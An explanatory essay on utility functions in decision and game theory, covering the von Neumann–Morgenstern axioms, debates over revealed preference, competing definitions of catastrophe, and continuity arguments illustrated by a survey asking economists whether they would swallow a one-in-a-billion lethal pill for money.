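# Utility functions, the ranking of outcomes and catastrophe in game theory

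## How a ranking of outcomes becomes a utility function

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. Decision theory is its counterpart for a single party. Both describe an agent, which may be a person, a firm, a government or sometimes a machine, by a utility function. This function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An outcome is one complete way the decision or game can end, as the model describes it.

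The idea is older than game theory. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that a sensible gambler averages the value that sums of money have for him, not the sums themselves. In 1906 the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that economics could drop amounts of satisfaction and keep only people's rankings. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern reintroduced amounts in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), deriving them from how people rank risks.

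In much everyday work, payoffs are easy to assign. A firm comparing two prices, for example, can take its payoffs from its accounts. Death, nuclear war and human extinction are harder to value because there is seldom a market price or a record of past choices to go by. The analyst still has to rank them, often with a number, and the recommended choice can depend on that number. It therefore matters where such numbers come from and what an agent must be like to have them.

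### An order without distances

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last as holiday destinations. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, or 7, 6.9 and −40. Any numbers will do as long as Cardiff's is the highest and Amsterdam's the lowest, because they represent only the order of the traveller's preferences. Economists call this ordinal utility.

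A finite list of outcomes has an ordinal utility function exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or judges them equally good. Transitivity means that an agent choosing a holiday who ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, also ranks Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Someone whose preferences run in a circle will swap Amsterdam for Bangkok, then Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pay a small sum to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, ending with the original holiday and less money.

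Ordinal numbers are not enough to choose between options whose outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one coin toss leads to an outcome numbered 2 or 4, and another leads to an outcome numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But the top outcome could just as well be numbered 10, since that leaves the agent's ranking unchanged. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second toss would look better. Most decisions about a catastrophe are decisions about a chance of one, so an analyst usually needs more than a ranking.

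### Distances from lotteries

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed solving this by asking the agent about risks, an approach von Neumann and Morgenstern later developed. A lottery here is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. We give the best outcome, Cardiff, utility 1 and the worst, Amsterdam, utility 0. We then look for the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the traveller finds exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If a 10% chance of Cardiff is too little and a 90% chance is more than enough, the answer is somewhere in between. If the traveller is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4, three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Another traveller with the same ranking might be indifferent at 1/10, and for that person Bangkok is hardly better than Amsterdam.

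Reading the number off in this way takes for granted that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

For the traveller's lottery this comes to 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 3/4. Why should anyone rank lotteries by an average? Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not assume that people do. They derived it from four conditions on preferences, none of which involves a number for how good an outcome is:

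1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
2. Transitivity: an agent who finds M at least as good as L, and N at least as good as M, finds N at least as good as L.
3. Continuity: for any best, middle and worst outcome, some lottery between best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers B to A, then a lottery with some chance of B, and otherwise C, is better than a lottery with the same chance of A, and otherwise C. If A and B are equally good, so are the two lotteries.

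By their theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Choosing a zero and a unit determines u uniquely. This is cardinal utility, in which the ratios of differences between utilities are meaningful, as well as their order.

The proof begins with continuity, which implies that every outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the best outcome and the worst. The outcome's utility is defined as the chance of the best outcome in that matching lottery. By independence, replacing each prize in any lottery with its matching lottery gives a result exactly as good as the original. Multiplying out the chances then gives a lottery that can end only in the best outcome or the worst (the theorem includes a technical assumption that the agent doesn't mind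 this step). Its chance of the best outcome is the sum of each prize's probability times that prize's utility, which is the original lottery's expected utility. By independence, the agent prefers whichever of two such lotteries has the higher chance of the best outcome, so ranking lotteries by preference and by expected utility gives the same order. For the first traveller, a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam has utility 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8, so the traveller prefers a 40% chance of Cardiff.

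Some of the axioms are disputed. Critics have objected to continuity when the worst outcome is death, and people regularly violate independence in a pattern the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In one example, people choose between two options in a draw with 100 tickets. The first pays $2,400 on every ticket. The second pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 tickets and nothing on the last one. Many people take the sure $2,400. If those 66 tickets are then changed to pay nothing under either option, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 tickets that pay $2,500, and many of the same people choose the $2,500. In each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so under independence they should not affect which option people prefer. No utility function for money is consistent with both preferences.

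How far the theorem applies to a given agent is therefore a question of fact, and for artificial agents that question is open. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) follows standard practice in AI safety research and models AI systems as expected-utility maximizers, but he calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption." He doubts the main argument for it, which is that any strong enough optimization process will remove violations of the theorem's conditions because they lead to sure losses.

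### What a utility of minus one million means

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. Multiplying the utilities of the traveller's holidays by 4 and adding 1 changes them from 0, 3/4 and 1 to 1, 4 and 5, and Bangkok is still three quarters of the way from the worst holiday to the best. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes every expected utility in the same way, so the same lottery still has the highest.

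Now suppose an analyst adds a fourth outcome, death in an air crash on the way, and gives it a utility of −1,000,000. This number has meaning only in relation to the utilities of the other outcomes. If Amsterdam is at 0 and Cardiff at 1, the drop from Amsterdam to the crash is a million times the step from Amsterdam up to Cardiff. A traveller who could have Amsterdam without risk would then fly to Cardiff as long as the chance of a crash was below one in 1,000,001. If Cardiff is instead at 1,000,000, with Amsterdam still at 0, the traveller would accept any risk of death up to one half for the better holiday.

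Rescaling can also remove the crash's large negative utility without changing the traveller's preferences. If we take the scale with Cardiff at 1, add 1,000,000 to every utility and divide by 1,000,001, the crash has utility 0, Amsterdam about 0.999999 and Cardiff 1. The highest acceptable risk is still one in 1,000,001. Tarsney relies on this freedom to rescale when he puts all his agents' utilities between 0 and 1. He can do so because he assumes a finite list of outcomes, which always has a worst member with a finite utility.

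The same freedom prevents comparisons of utility between people. Two travellers may share the same ranking and the same 3/4, even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option. This difference does not appear in their utility functions. Adding one person's utility to another's, or weighing one country's losses against another's, requires a further assumption about how the two scales relate.

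### Payoffs in a game

In a game each player picks a strategy, and the strategies together fix the outcome. A player's payoff is the utility that player gets from the outcome. For two players with two strategies each, the whole game fits in a payoff matrix. The philosopher Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, discusses this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game of all, with Adam's payoff first in each cell and Eve's second:

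| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays Dove | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Adam plays Hawk | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Eve plays Dove, Adam gets 3 from Dove and 4 from Hawk. If she plays Hawk, he gets 1 from Dove and 2 from Hawk. Hawk is better for him either way, so it is a dominant strategy. By symmetry, it is dominant for Eve too. If both play Hawk, each gets 2, but each would have gotten 3 if both had played Dove.

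Most games have no dominant strategies, so game theorists analyze them with a weaker notion, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In this game, the Nash equilibrium is Hawk against Hawk, because a player who switched to Dove would drop from 2 to 1. Dove against Dove is not an equilibrium, because either player could go from 3 to 4 by switching to Hawk.

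This reasoning used only the order of the payoffs, so replacing every 4 with 400 would not change the equilibrium. (Cardinal utility becomes necessary when players randomize or are unsure what the other will do.) Changing the order can change the equilibrium. If a clash of two Hawks meant nuclear war, and both players ranked it below giving way, the payoffs 2 and 1 would trade places, Dove would become the better reply to Hawk, and neither player would have a dominant strategy any more.

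### What "preferred" means

According to textbooks, an agent always prefers the outcome with the higher utility. This is either true by definition or a claim about how people behave, depending on what "prefer" means.

On the revealed-preference reading, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson's work of 1938, preferences are patterns in choices. The game theorist Ken Binmore has defended this reading for games for decades. Lehtinen quotes him as calling it "nonsense" to say that Adam chooses an outcome because its utility is greater. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where Adam and Eve can each play Hawk or Dove, the theorist first asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had played Dove. Adam would play Hawk, so the theorist gives him the larger number for that outcome. If someone plays Dove instead, the analysis still holds, because the choice shows that the person was not in a Prisoner's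 Dilemma. The claim that agents prefer the higher number cannot be false on this reading, since the numbers are assigned to match their choices.

Choices do not supply enough numbers to fill in a payoff matrix. The philosopher Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, considers a game in which one player moves first and the other then picks from what is left. To move well, the first player needs preferences among outcomes that only the second can select, and the first player's choices can never reveal those preferences. Lehtinen adds that observers see only the moves people make, never the results of the moves they avoid. He thinks it doesn't help to ask what Adam would do if he already knew Eve's move, because that question replaces the game with a one-person decision. If that question were allowed, one could also ask Adam to choose between Dove-Dove and Hawk-Hawk, and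 he would choose Dove-Dove.

This objection is especially strong for catastrophes. No government has chosen or rejected all-out nuclear war from a set of options whose results it knew. A defender of revealed preference can appeal to what a government would choose in such a case, but a hypothetical choice can't be observed, and the view was attractive because it needed only observations.

Hausman offers a mentalist alternative, in which a preference is a state of mind that ranks options by everything the agent thinks matters. Preferences cause choices only together with beliefs, so someone who wrongly thinks the better option has sold out will buy the worse one and still prefer the better. Utility only indicates how high an option stands in the ranking, and is not a special good that people pursue. On this view, it is a generalization about people that they choose the highest-ranked option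 they believe is available. Hausman grants that it has many exceptions, since people settle for what is good enough and their rankings shift with context. He thinks it is a fair approximation in narrow settings, such as a buyer choosing from a shortlist of cars.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend a similar view by comparison with physics. Nobody sees an electron directly, but physicists take electrons to exist because their best theories include them, and the best theories of choice likewise include preferences and beliefs. They argue that an economist may use only choices as evidence without concluding that choices are all there is.

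Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, raised the standard objection to this approach in 1977. He complained that economists use a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual behaviour. But people sometimes act from commitment, as when they keep a promise or refuse to profit from a wrong, knowing that they will be worse off. They then seem to deliberately choose an outcome they rank lower.

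Binmore replies that commitment belongs in the payoffs. If Adam cares about keeping his word, then being richer after breaking it and being poorer after keeping it are different outcomes, and the matrix should give each its own payoff. Hausman reaches much the same conclusion from his definition of preference, which already includes moral commitments and need not track self-interest. A voter may want one party to win the Senate while convinced that the other would serve her better. So a person who acts from commitment still chooses what she ranks highest. Sen refutes only the equation of preference with personal advantage, which the theorem does not assume.

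An example from Sen, retold by Dietrich and List, shows how such redescription works and what is wrong with it. A polite dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples yields both choices, but the guest is consistent if the outcomes are described as "taking the biggest apple left" and "leaving a bigger one for someone else." However, any pattern of choices can be made consistent this way. Allais's subjects become consistent too if "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for sure" counts as a worse outcome than plain "nothing." As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory that can fit every pattern of behaviour no longer sets any standard. One response is to limit which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. Another is to give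 up the standard and treat expected utility as a way to organize descriptions of people.

The guest may be polite, want the host's esteem, or be following a rule, and all three explanations fit the choice of apples. A mentalist can use evidence about the guest's motives to decide between them, which a strict revealed-preference theorist can't do. Dietrich and List would ask the guest, and look at what the guest does elsewhere. The mentalist position seems better, but it makes the utility numbers depend on facts about minds that are hard to check, and Hausman himself thinks that nobody has a complete and transitive ranking of whole states of the world. The dispute continues, with Beck (2024) arguing against a recent revival of the behavioural view in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. It matters in practice when a player threatens something that goes against its own ranking, as a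 government that promises nuclear retaliation may do, because a theorist who writes a taste for retaliation into the payoffs has assumed that the threat is believable.

### Rankings with gaps

Completeness holds automatically if preferences are choices, because a person facing two options has to do something. If preferences are judgments, it can fail, because the person may have no judgment about how the options compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people in the world learning to read versus two more people living to sixty. A minister might be unable to rank these outcomes without finding them equally good. If the minister did find them equally good, adding one dollar to either would make it the preferred outcome, and here it doesn't.

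No single utility function captures such a minister's ranking, because giving two unranked outcomes equal numbers would imply indifference and giving them unequal numbers would imply a preference. In 1962 Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, showed how much of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem holds without completeness. A function can still respect every preference the agent has, but it also ranks the pairs about which the agent has no view, so nobody can recover the preferences from it. Philosophers now often describe such an agent with a set of utility functions. A common rule then discards an option only if some alternative has at least as high an expected utility on every function in the set and a higher one on at least one. If the functions differ widely on how bad a disaster would be, that rule may discard very little. A more cautious rule scores each option by its lowest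 expected utility on any function in the set and chooses the option with the highest score.

### Three definitions of catastrophe

On 11 November 2000, a fire on a funicular train at Kaprun in Austria killed 155 people. The regional governor called it a catastrophe, and the country observed two days of mourning. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Stefánsson asks why the fire counts as a catastrophe when few people would say the same of the 552 deaths on Austrian roads "that same year." He misdates the fire to 2010, the year those 552 people died. In 2000, 976 people died on Austrian roads, according to Eurostat figures in the Czech Statistical Office's *Victims in road accidents*, so the gap between the two tolls was larger than he suggests.

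The philosopher Martin Peterson defines an outcome as catastrophic for an agent if its utility is at or below some threshold n. If the agent's utility function is rescaled, n must be rescaled with it. The threshold also differs between agents, so a small child's death is a catastrophe for the parents and usually not for the country. The fire can fall below Austria's threshold while each road accident stays above it. Whether all the road deaths together fall below it depends, as Stefánsson observes, on whether they count as one outcome. If raising the speed limit led to 155 extra deaths over four months, it would be natural to treat them as one result of one decision, and they might well fall below n.

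An expected-utility maximizer, though, ignores the threshold and weighs an outcome just below n by its utility and probability, exactly as it would an outcome just above. Peterson himself proved that a special aversion to outcomes below the threshold conflicts with principles weaker than the expected-utility axioms.

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney defined "more catastrophic" for risks instead of outcomes. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one with more deaths at a lower probability is more catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death. Similarly, if exactly one person died on the roads every day, and trains had a 1/155 chance each day of an accident that killed 155, the trains would carry the more catastrophic risk.

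Expected utility theory can represent an aversion to catastrophe in Keeney's sense. If the utility of k deaths is −k, the certain death and the one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both have an expected utility of −1. If it is −k², so that each further death counts for more than the last, the certain death still has an expected utility of −1, but the gamble has one of −1,000,000. Whether society ought to use the steeper function is a separate question, and doing so can conflict with fairness. Stefánsson imagines a remote village with two doctors, Ann and Bob. One policy will kill exactly one of them, with each equally likely to die. The other has an even chance of killing both or neither. Expected deaths are the same, but the policy that guarantees the doctors the same fate might also leave the village with no doctor.

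Keeney's definition also needs exact probabilities, which nobody has for the risks that people most often call catastrophic, such as those from artificial intelligence or geoengineering.

In a 2004 book, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner defined a catastrophe as an event that does harm so great and sudden that it seems "discontinuous with the flow of events that preceded it." Kaprun fits this definition, but road deaths do not, however many there are. Posner's definition requires a gap between catastrophes and lesser harms, whereas under Peterson's a tiny difference in utility can separate a catastrophe from a misfortune, and under Keeney's a single death can decide which of two risks is more catastrophic. Stefánsson suggests that if the gap is real, it might be rational to handle such risks by some method other than expected utility. Suddenness alone is not enough to justify this,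 because a sudden harm can still have a finite place on the agent's scale, as the air crash did. The theorem fails to apply only if the gap is in the agent's preferences, so that the agent would not accept any chance of the catastrophe, however small, for a modest gain. Continuity then fails, and the analyst has no matching lottery from which to work out the catastrophe's utility.

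## A one-in-a-billion chance of death for money

Most people prefer 5 cents to 2 cents, and 2 cents to death. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1966), in *Exposition of the theory of choice under uncertainty*, used an example of this kind to show how much the continuity axiom demands. Since 2 cents ranks between the other two outcomes, continuity requires that some lottery between 5 cents and death be as good as 2 cents for certain. That lottery must include some chance of death, because 5 cents for certain would be better than 2 cents. By independence, a lottery with a smaller but nonzero chance of death is better than the 2 cents. An agent who satisfies the axioms will therefore accept some risk of death for an extra 3 cents.

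The risk may be very small. In 2004 the US Environmental Protection Agency valued the prevention of one death at $5.5 million, and at that rate 3 cents pays for about a one-in-183-million chance of death. Arrow, whose own version compared receiving one cent with receiving nothing, admitted that the conclusion may sound "outrageous at first blush," but he kept the axiom and suggested imagining a billion dollars in place of the cent. An agent who satisfies continuity would accept a small enough risk of death for either amount, though the risk would have to be smaller for the cent.

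### The pill question

Chanel and Chichilnisky (2011), in *Valuing life*, report an experiment with more money at stake. In February 1998 the members of a French research centre for quantitative economics received an e-mail asking them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them lethal. If they swallowed one and survived, they would get €152,450 tax-free (a million francs in the 1998 question). Of the 64 people who answered, 33 said no. In January 2009 the same question went to the original sample and to newer members of the centre, and 77 of 120 said no.

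Dividing €152,450 by a chance of one in a billion gives about €152.4 trillion. Chanel and Chichilnisky conclude that, if expected utility theory is right, everyone who refused valued their own life at more than this, which is about seven times what the world produced in 1998. Economists usually estimate the value of a life at $1.7 million to $7 million. Even at $7 million, a fair payment for swallowing the pill would be less than one cent.

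The division assumes that the last euro of the prize is worth as much to the agent as the first, and expected utility theory makes no such assumption. For an expected-utility maximizer, a refusal means only that

u(alive and richer) − u(alive) < 10⁻⁹ · [u(alive and richer) − u(dead)]

In words, the utility gained from an extra €152,450 is less than a billionth of the difference in utility between life with that money and death. Someone with little use for more money can meet this condition without putting a price in the trillions on anything. One researcher who said yes in 1998 and no in 2009 explained, "I am now married with twins, fully happy and I want nothing more."

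*Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) treats being alive as a sum of money added to the agent's wealth, and assumes that the value of extra money falls at a constant exponential rate. At one such rate, a person who values life at $7 million is indifferent about taking the pill. The function doesn't imply absurd caution about small bets, since even at a somewhat faster rate, a coin toss between $100 and $200 is worth $149.98 to the agent. At least some of the refusals are therefore consistent with expected utility and an ordinary value of life.

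The choice was hypothetical, so nobody took a pill or received any money. Chanel and Chichilnisky defend the answers on the grounds that the respondents were colleagues who had volunteered, the topic was entertaining and answering took five minutes. They also cite a review of 74 experiments, in most of which higher payments had no effect on average performance. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that respondents answered carefully, but they do not show that people would do what they say. Ignorance of probability is unlikely to explain the refusals, since 84% of the 1998 respondents had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. Chanel and Chichilnisky suspect instead that those who refused thought about the poison and disregarded the odds. One person switched from yes to no partly because the ratio of gain to risk had looked better in francs than in euros, although the prize bought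 the same amount.

The e-mail also offered only one sum at one probability. A person who refuses at one in a billion might accept at one in a trillion, and continuity fails only for someone who would refuse the same sum at every probability above zero. Some comments suggest that refusal was not absolute. Three people thought the sum was too small, and another would have accepted it in near-absolute poverty. Blasco and Chichilnisky state that some subjects would refuse however small the chance of poison. They are right that no utility function could represent this, because as the chance shrinks towards zero, the expected utility of swallowing the pill approaches the utility of being alive and richer, which is higher than the utility of being alive without the money. But the questionnaire, as Chanel and Chichilnisky describe it, did not ask about any other probability.

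Of the 57 people who answered in both years, 15 changed their answer, 12 of them from yes to no. Nine of the 15 had had children in the meantime. Chanel and Chichilnisky see this as conflicting with the standard theory, in which each payment has one definite risk that the person will accept for it. However, a utility function describes someone's preferences at a given time, and new parents may rank their own death lower than they used to. One of the three who switched to yes said it was because everyday life carried much bigger risks without such a high reward.

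### Crossing a road for a banknote

That reason is also the usual defence of continuity. Stefánsson's *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* (2021) gives the example of someone who crosses a street, notices a £5 note on the other side and goes back for it. The gain is tiny, and a car might kill the person on the way. If the chance of that is above one in a billion, an expected-utility maximizer who goes back for £5 would also swallow the pill for €152,450.

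Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, accept that people take such risks and may be perfectly sensible to do so. But they point out that if continuity is a requirement of rationality, a person who would leave the banknote where it is, because no chance of death is worth £5, must be making a mistake. Other people's willingness to cross the road does not show that this person is mistaken. Stefánsson adds that those who go back may not think of the danger at all.

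A stronger defence of continuity considers many choices together. Someone who refuses the pill offer a thousand times gives up more than €152 million to avoid a total risk of death of about one in a million. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that a decision can be reasonable on its own even if the policy behind it would be irrational. This is plausible for an offer that comes once in a lifetime, but less convincing for crossing roads, because each crossing is much like the last and the person knows that thousands more will follow.

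### Survival first, money second

A person who would refuse the pill at any odds can still have orderly preferences. If we drop continuity and keep the other three axioms, we can still represent those preferences with numbers, but we may need several utility functions. Nakamura credits the mathematician Melvin Hausner with first extending von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory in this way, in 1954. The method is called lexicographic utility, and *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) explains how it works. The agent first compares two lotteries by their expected utility on the first function. The agent uses the second function only if these are exactly equal, and the third only if the second also gives a tie, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. With n outcomes, the agent never needs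 more than n − 1 functions.

In one of their examples, the first function gives bankruptcy 0 and every other outcome 1, while the second increases with wealth. The agent minimizes the chance of bankruptcy, and maximizes expected wealth only among options that have the same chance of it. If death replaces bankruptcy, the expected value of the first function is 1 if the agent declines the pill and 0.999999999 if it swallows it. The agent declines however large the prize is, because money affects only the second function. An agent that gave death a utility of minus infinity would also decline, but every lottery with any chance of death would then have an expected utility of minus infinity. That agent would be indifferent between a one-in-a-billion chance of death and an even chance, whereas the lexicographic agent prefers the smaller chance.

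The trouble is that this agent would spend all its spare money on tiny gains in safety. Suppose it has €100,000 in savings it doesn't need to stay alive, and faces a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident this year. A safety device for €99,999 would cut that chance by one in a billion. Buying it raises the first expected utility from 0.999999 to 0.999999001, so the agent buys it. It would then spend its last euro on a further cut of one in a trillion. A person who valued life at $7 million would pay less than a cent for the device.

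Arrhenius and Rabinowicz state the objection in general terms. Even if the first function has only two values, 1 for life and 0 for death, the chance of staying alive can vary by any amount, however small, and any difference in it outweighs everything else. Since almost any choice, such as which way to walk to work, changes that chance a little, the agent would almost never use the second function. Rules that put humanity's survival first have the same structure.

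### Extra weight for rare extremes

Chichilnisky's own proposal is an agent that gives extreme events extra weight and still makes trade-offs. In her framework, a lottery assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, such as each possible average temperature of the planet, and there are infinitely many states. Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, proposes three axioms for ranking such lotteries:

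1. The value of a lottery is a linear function of its utilities in the various states, and changing all of these by a small amount changes the value only a little.
2. The ranking is sensitive to rare events.
3. The ranking is sensitive to frequent events.

Her definition of "insensitive" is important. A ranking is insensitive to rare events if, for any two lotteries where one is better, there is some probability ε below which events don't matter: however we change the outcomes of both lotteries in an event less likely than ε, the better one stays better. The second axiom excludes such rankings, and the third excludes rankings that respond only to rare events. Expected utility satisfies the first and third axioms but not the second. Chichilnisky proves that any ranking that satisfies all three has the form

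W(L) = λ · EU(L) + (1 − λ) · R(L)

where λ is strictly between 0 and 1 and R puts all its weight on events of arbitrarily small probability. For simple cases, Chanel and Chichilnisky describe the rule as similar to mixing expected utility with maximin, which judges an option by its worst outcome.

Blasco and Chichilnisky apply the formula to the pill, with life worth $3 million, a prize of $220,000 and utility measured in dollars. Their R is the utility of the outcome in which the agent dies and only the prize remains, or 220,000. As the chance of poison shrinks towards zero, the value of swallowing the pill approaches

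λ · 3,220,000 + (1 − λ) · 220,000

Declining is worth 3,000,000. If λ is 0.95, swallowing is worth about 3,070,000, and the agent accepts once the chance of death is small enough. If λ is 0.9, swallowing is worth at most 2,920,000, so the agent refuses at any odds. The dividing line is a λ of just under 0.93. Unlike the lexicographic agent, an agent with a λ of 0.9 would accept a small enough risk for any prize above $300,000.

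The criterion also fits the choices Allais described. If we take dollars at face value, set λ at 0.99 and let R be the worst outcome, the draw with one losing ticket is worth 0.99 · $2,409, or about $2,385, so the agent takes the sure $2,400. When both options include losing tickets, the worst outcome is the same for both, and the agent prefers the 33 tickets at $2,500.

Other consequences are less attractive. If λ is 0.9 and R is again the worst outcome, an agent who values life at $3 million would pay about a quarter of a cent to cut a two-in-a-billion chance of death to one in a billion. It would pay about $300,000 to remove the remaining chance, because death stops being the worst outcome only when its probability reaches zero. In real life, a person who declines the pill might still die of something else that day. Death is then the worst outcome of both options, so the extra weight on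 it cancels out and the agent takes the money.

Chichilnisky's case against expected utility depends on her claim that it is insensitive to rare events. In her proof, lottery x has a higher expected utility than lottery y by δ, and all utilities lie between −K and K. Changing the outcomes of x in an event less likely than ε changes its expected utility by less than 2Kε, which is a third of δ when ε is δ/(6K). The same is true of y, so x still has the higher expected utility after both lotteries are changed.

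The proof is valid, but its threshold depends on which lotteries are compared. With K equal to 1, a gap of 0.6 in expected utility gives a threshold of one in ten, and a gap of six trillionths gives one in a trillion. If two lotteries differ only in what happens when someone picks the lethal pill, the gap is at most 2K times one in a billion. The threshold is then at most a third of one in a billion, which is below the probability of picking that pill. The same calculation works for any event with a positive probability. Such an event therefore always counts in expected utility, and someone with little use for €152,450 will refuse the pill because of a one-in-a-billion chance of death.

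"Insensitive" in her sense means that, for any two options, some risk is too small to reverse the agent's preference between them. Arrow's example already made that point. Her later paper, *The topology of fear* (Chichilnisky 2009), presents insensitivity to rare events as equivalent to Arrow's version of the continuity axiom when utility is bounded. So the label doesn't add a new objection to continuity. Her further claim, that cost-benefit analysis gives too little weight to unlikely disasters, needs a separate argument about how much weight they should have.

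The economist Peter Hammond (2015) points out in *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans* that her approach has the drawback of allowing probabilities that are only finitely additive. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that if an event can happen in infinitely many separate ways, its probability is the sum of theirs. The weights in R aren't countably additive, since they can be zero for every single state and still come to one for all the states together.

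This is a problem for the pill example because a billion pills are a finite number of possibilities, and if each has a weight of zero, so do all of them together. Chanel and Chichilnisky note that when every event has at least some minimum probability, the second axiom rules nothing out and expected utility satisfies all three. The maximin version avoids this problem but breaks the first axiom, because taking the worst outcome is not a linear operation. Blasco and Chichilnisky get their result by representing the pills as stretches of a continuous line and placing all the weight of R around a point where the pill is lethal. The axioms don't require the weight to go there, so the modeller has in effect chosen which event gets that weight.

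Hammond conjectures that a theory with ordinary additivity could also account for catastrophes. He draws partly on the economist Michael Jones-Lee, who in 1974 described a critical probability above which no compensation for a risk is enough. Expected utility theory allows for such a threshold. Suppose death has a utility of 0, a person's present life has 0.9, and no amount of money can raise it above 1. That person will refuse any risk of death above 10%, whatever the payment. If the contented parent of twins is already within a ten-billionth of the maximum, the parent will refuse the pill's one-in-a-billion risk for any payment, but would still accept a small enough risk for enough money. Hammond also suggests giving rare events infinitesimal probabilities, smaller than any positive number. Such events would only break ties between options with equal ordinary expected utilities, so they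 could not explain a refusal at one in a billion.

### From small losses to the worst one

In 2001 the philosopher Larry Temkin argued that accepting continuity for small losses conflicts with rejecting it for disasters, given transitivity and the principle that exchanging a prize for an equally good one leaves a lottery's value unchanged. He discussed a series of incomes that starts above $1 million a year and falls to nothing in steps of one dollar. A good enough chance of gaining a dollar seems to make up for a small risk of losing one. But for someone at the top, no chance of one more dollar seems worth any risk of losing everything.

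Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that his proof was circular, because he had given each lottery a numerical expected utility, which immediately implies continuity. Their better proof uses five outcomes, from a (the best) to e (the worst). It assumes that b is as good as an even chance of a or c, c as good as an even chance of b or d, and d as good as an even chance of c or e. Replacing c in the first lottery with its equivalent, and then d with its own, shows that b is as good as a compound lottery with a 1/8 chance of e and a best possible prize of a. Jensen (2012) takes up the same argument in *Unacceptable Risks and the Continuity Axiom*. Stefánsson credits all three philosophers with showing that continuity between neighbouring outcomes, together with independence and transitivity, leads to continuity in general.

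Exchanging prizes in this way relies on a form of independence, so anyone who sides with Allais's subjects could reject the proof at that point. Stefánsson's version closes this way out. It concerns agents who, when there is no risk, want as much as possible of something that varies by small amounts, such as lifetime income. Number the outcomes from O₁, the worst, to Oₙ, the best, and write [A, p, C] for a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise C. He makes three assumptions:

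1. Continuity between neighbours: each outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the outcome just above it and the one just below.
2. Downward trade-off: if the worse prize in a lottery drops by one step, some higher chance of the better prize, still short of certainty, makes up for it.
3. Transitivity, which the proof needs only for indifference.

With five outcomes, and ~ for "exactly as good as," the proof might run as follows:

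- O₄ ~ [O₅, 1/2, O₃], by continuity between neighbours
- [O₅, 1/2, O₃] ~ [O₅, 2/3, O₂], by downward trade-off
- [O₅, 2/3, O₂] ~ [O₅, 3/4, O₁], by downward trade-off
- O₄ ~ [O₅, 3/4, O₁], by transitivity

These fractions suit an agent for whom every step matters equally. Other agents would have other fractions, but the chance of O₅ is always below 1, so O₁ always has some probability. A longer list of outcomes only adds more lines like the third. The agent ends up willing to exchange the second-best outcome for a gamble that offers a tiny improvement and some risk of the worst. To derive the full continuity axiom, Stefánsson adds a matching upward trade-off. If the better prize improves by one step, some lower chance of it leaves the lottery exactly as good as before.

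This argument also applies to death, even though a person is either alive or dead, because remaining life can shrink from forty years to nothing a minute at a time. The result is a series much like Temkin's incomes. Someone who accepts all three assumptions along the whole series must accept some chance of dying now to gain one more minute at the end of a long life.

Giving up transitivity would avoid the conclusion, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call that a desperate measure and would instead give up continuity between neighbours. Somewhere in Temkin's series a satisfactory income gives way to an unsatisfactory one, and they think a person at that point can reasonably refuse to risk crossing the line for a dollar, however small the risk. Nobody can say exactly where the line is, so continuity never looks clearly false at any particular step. They compare this to the ancient puzzle of the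 heap of sand, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

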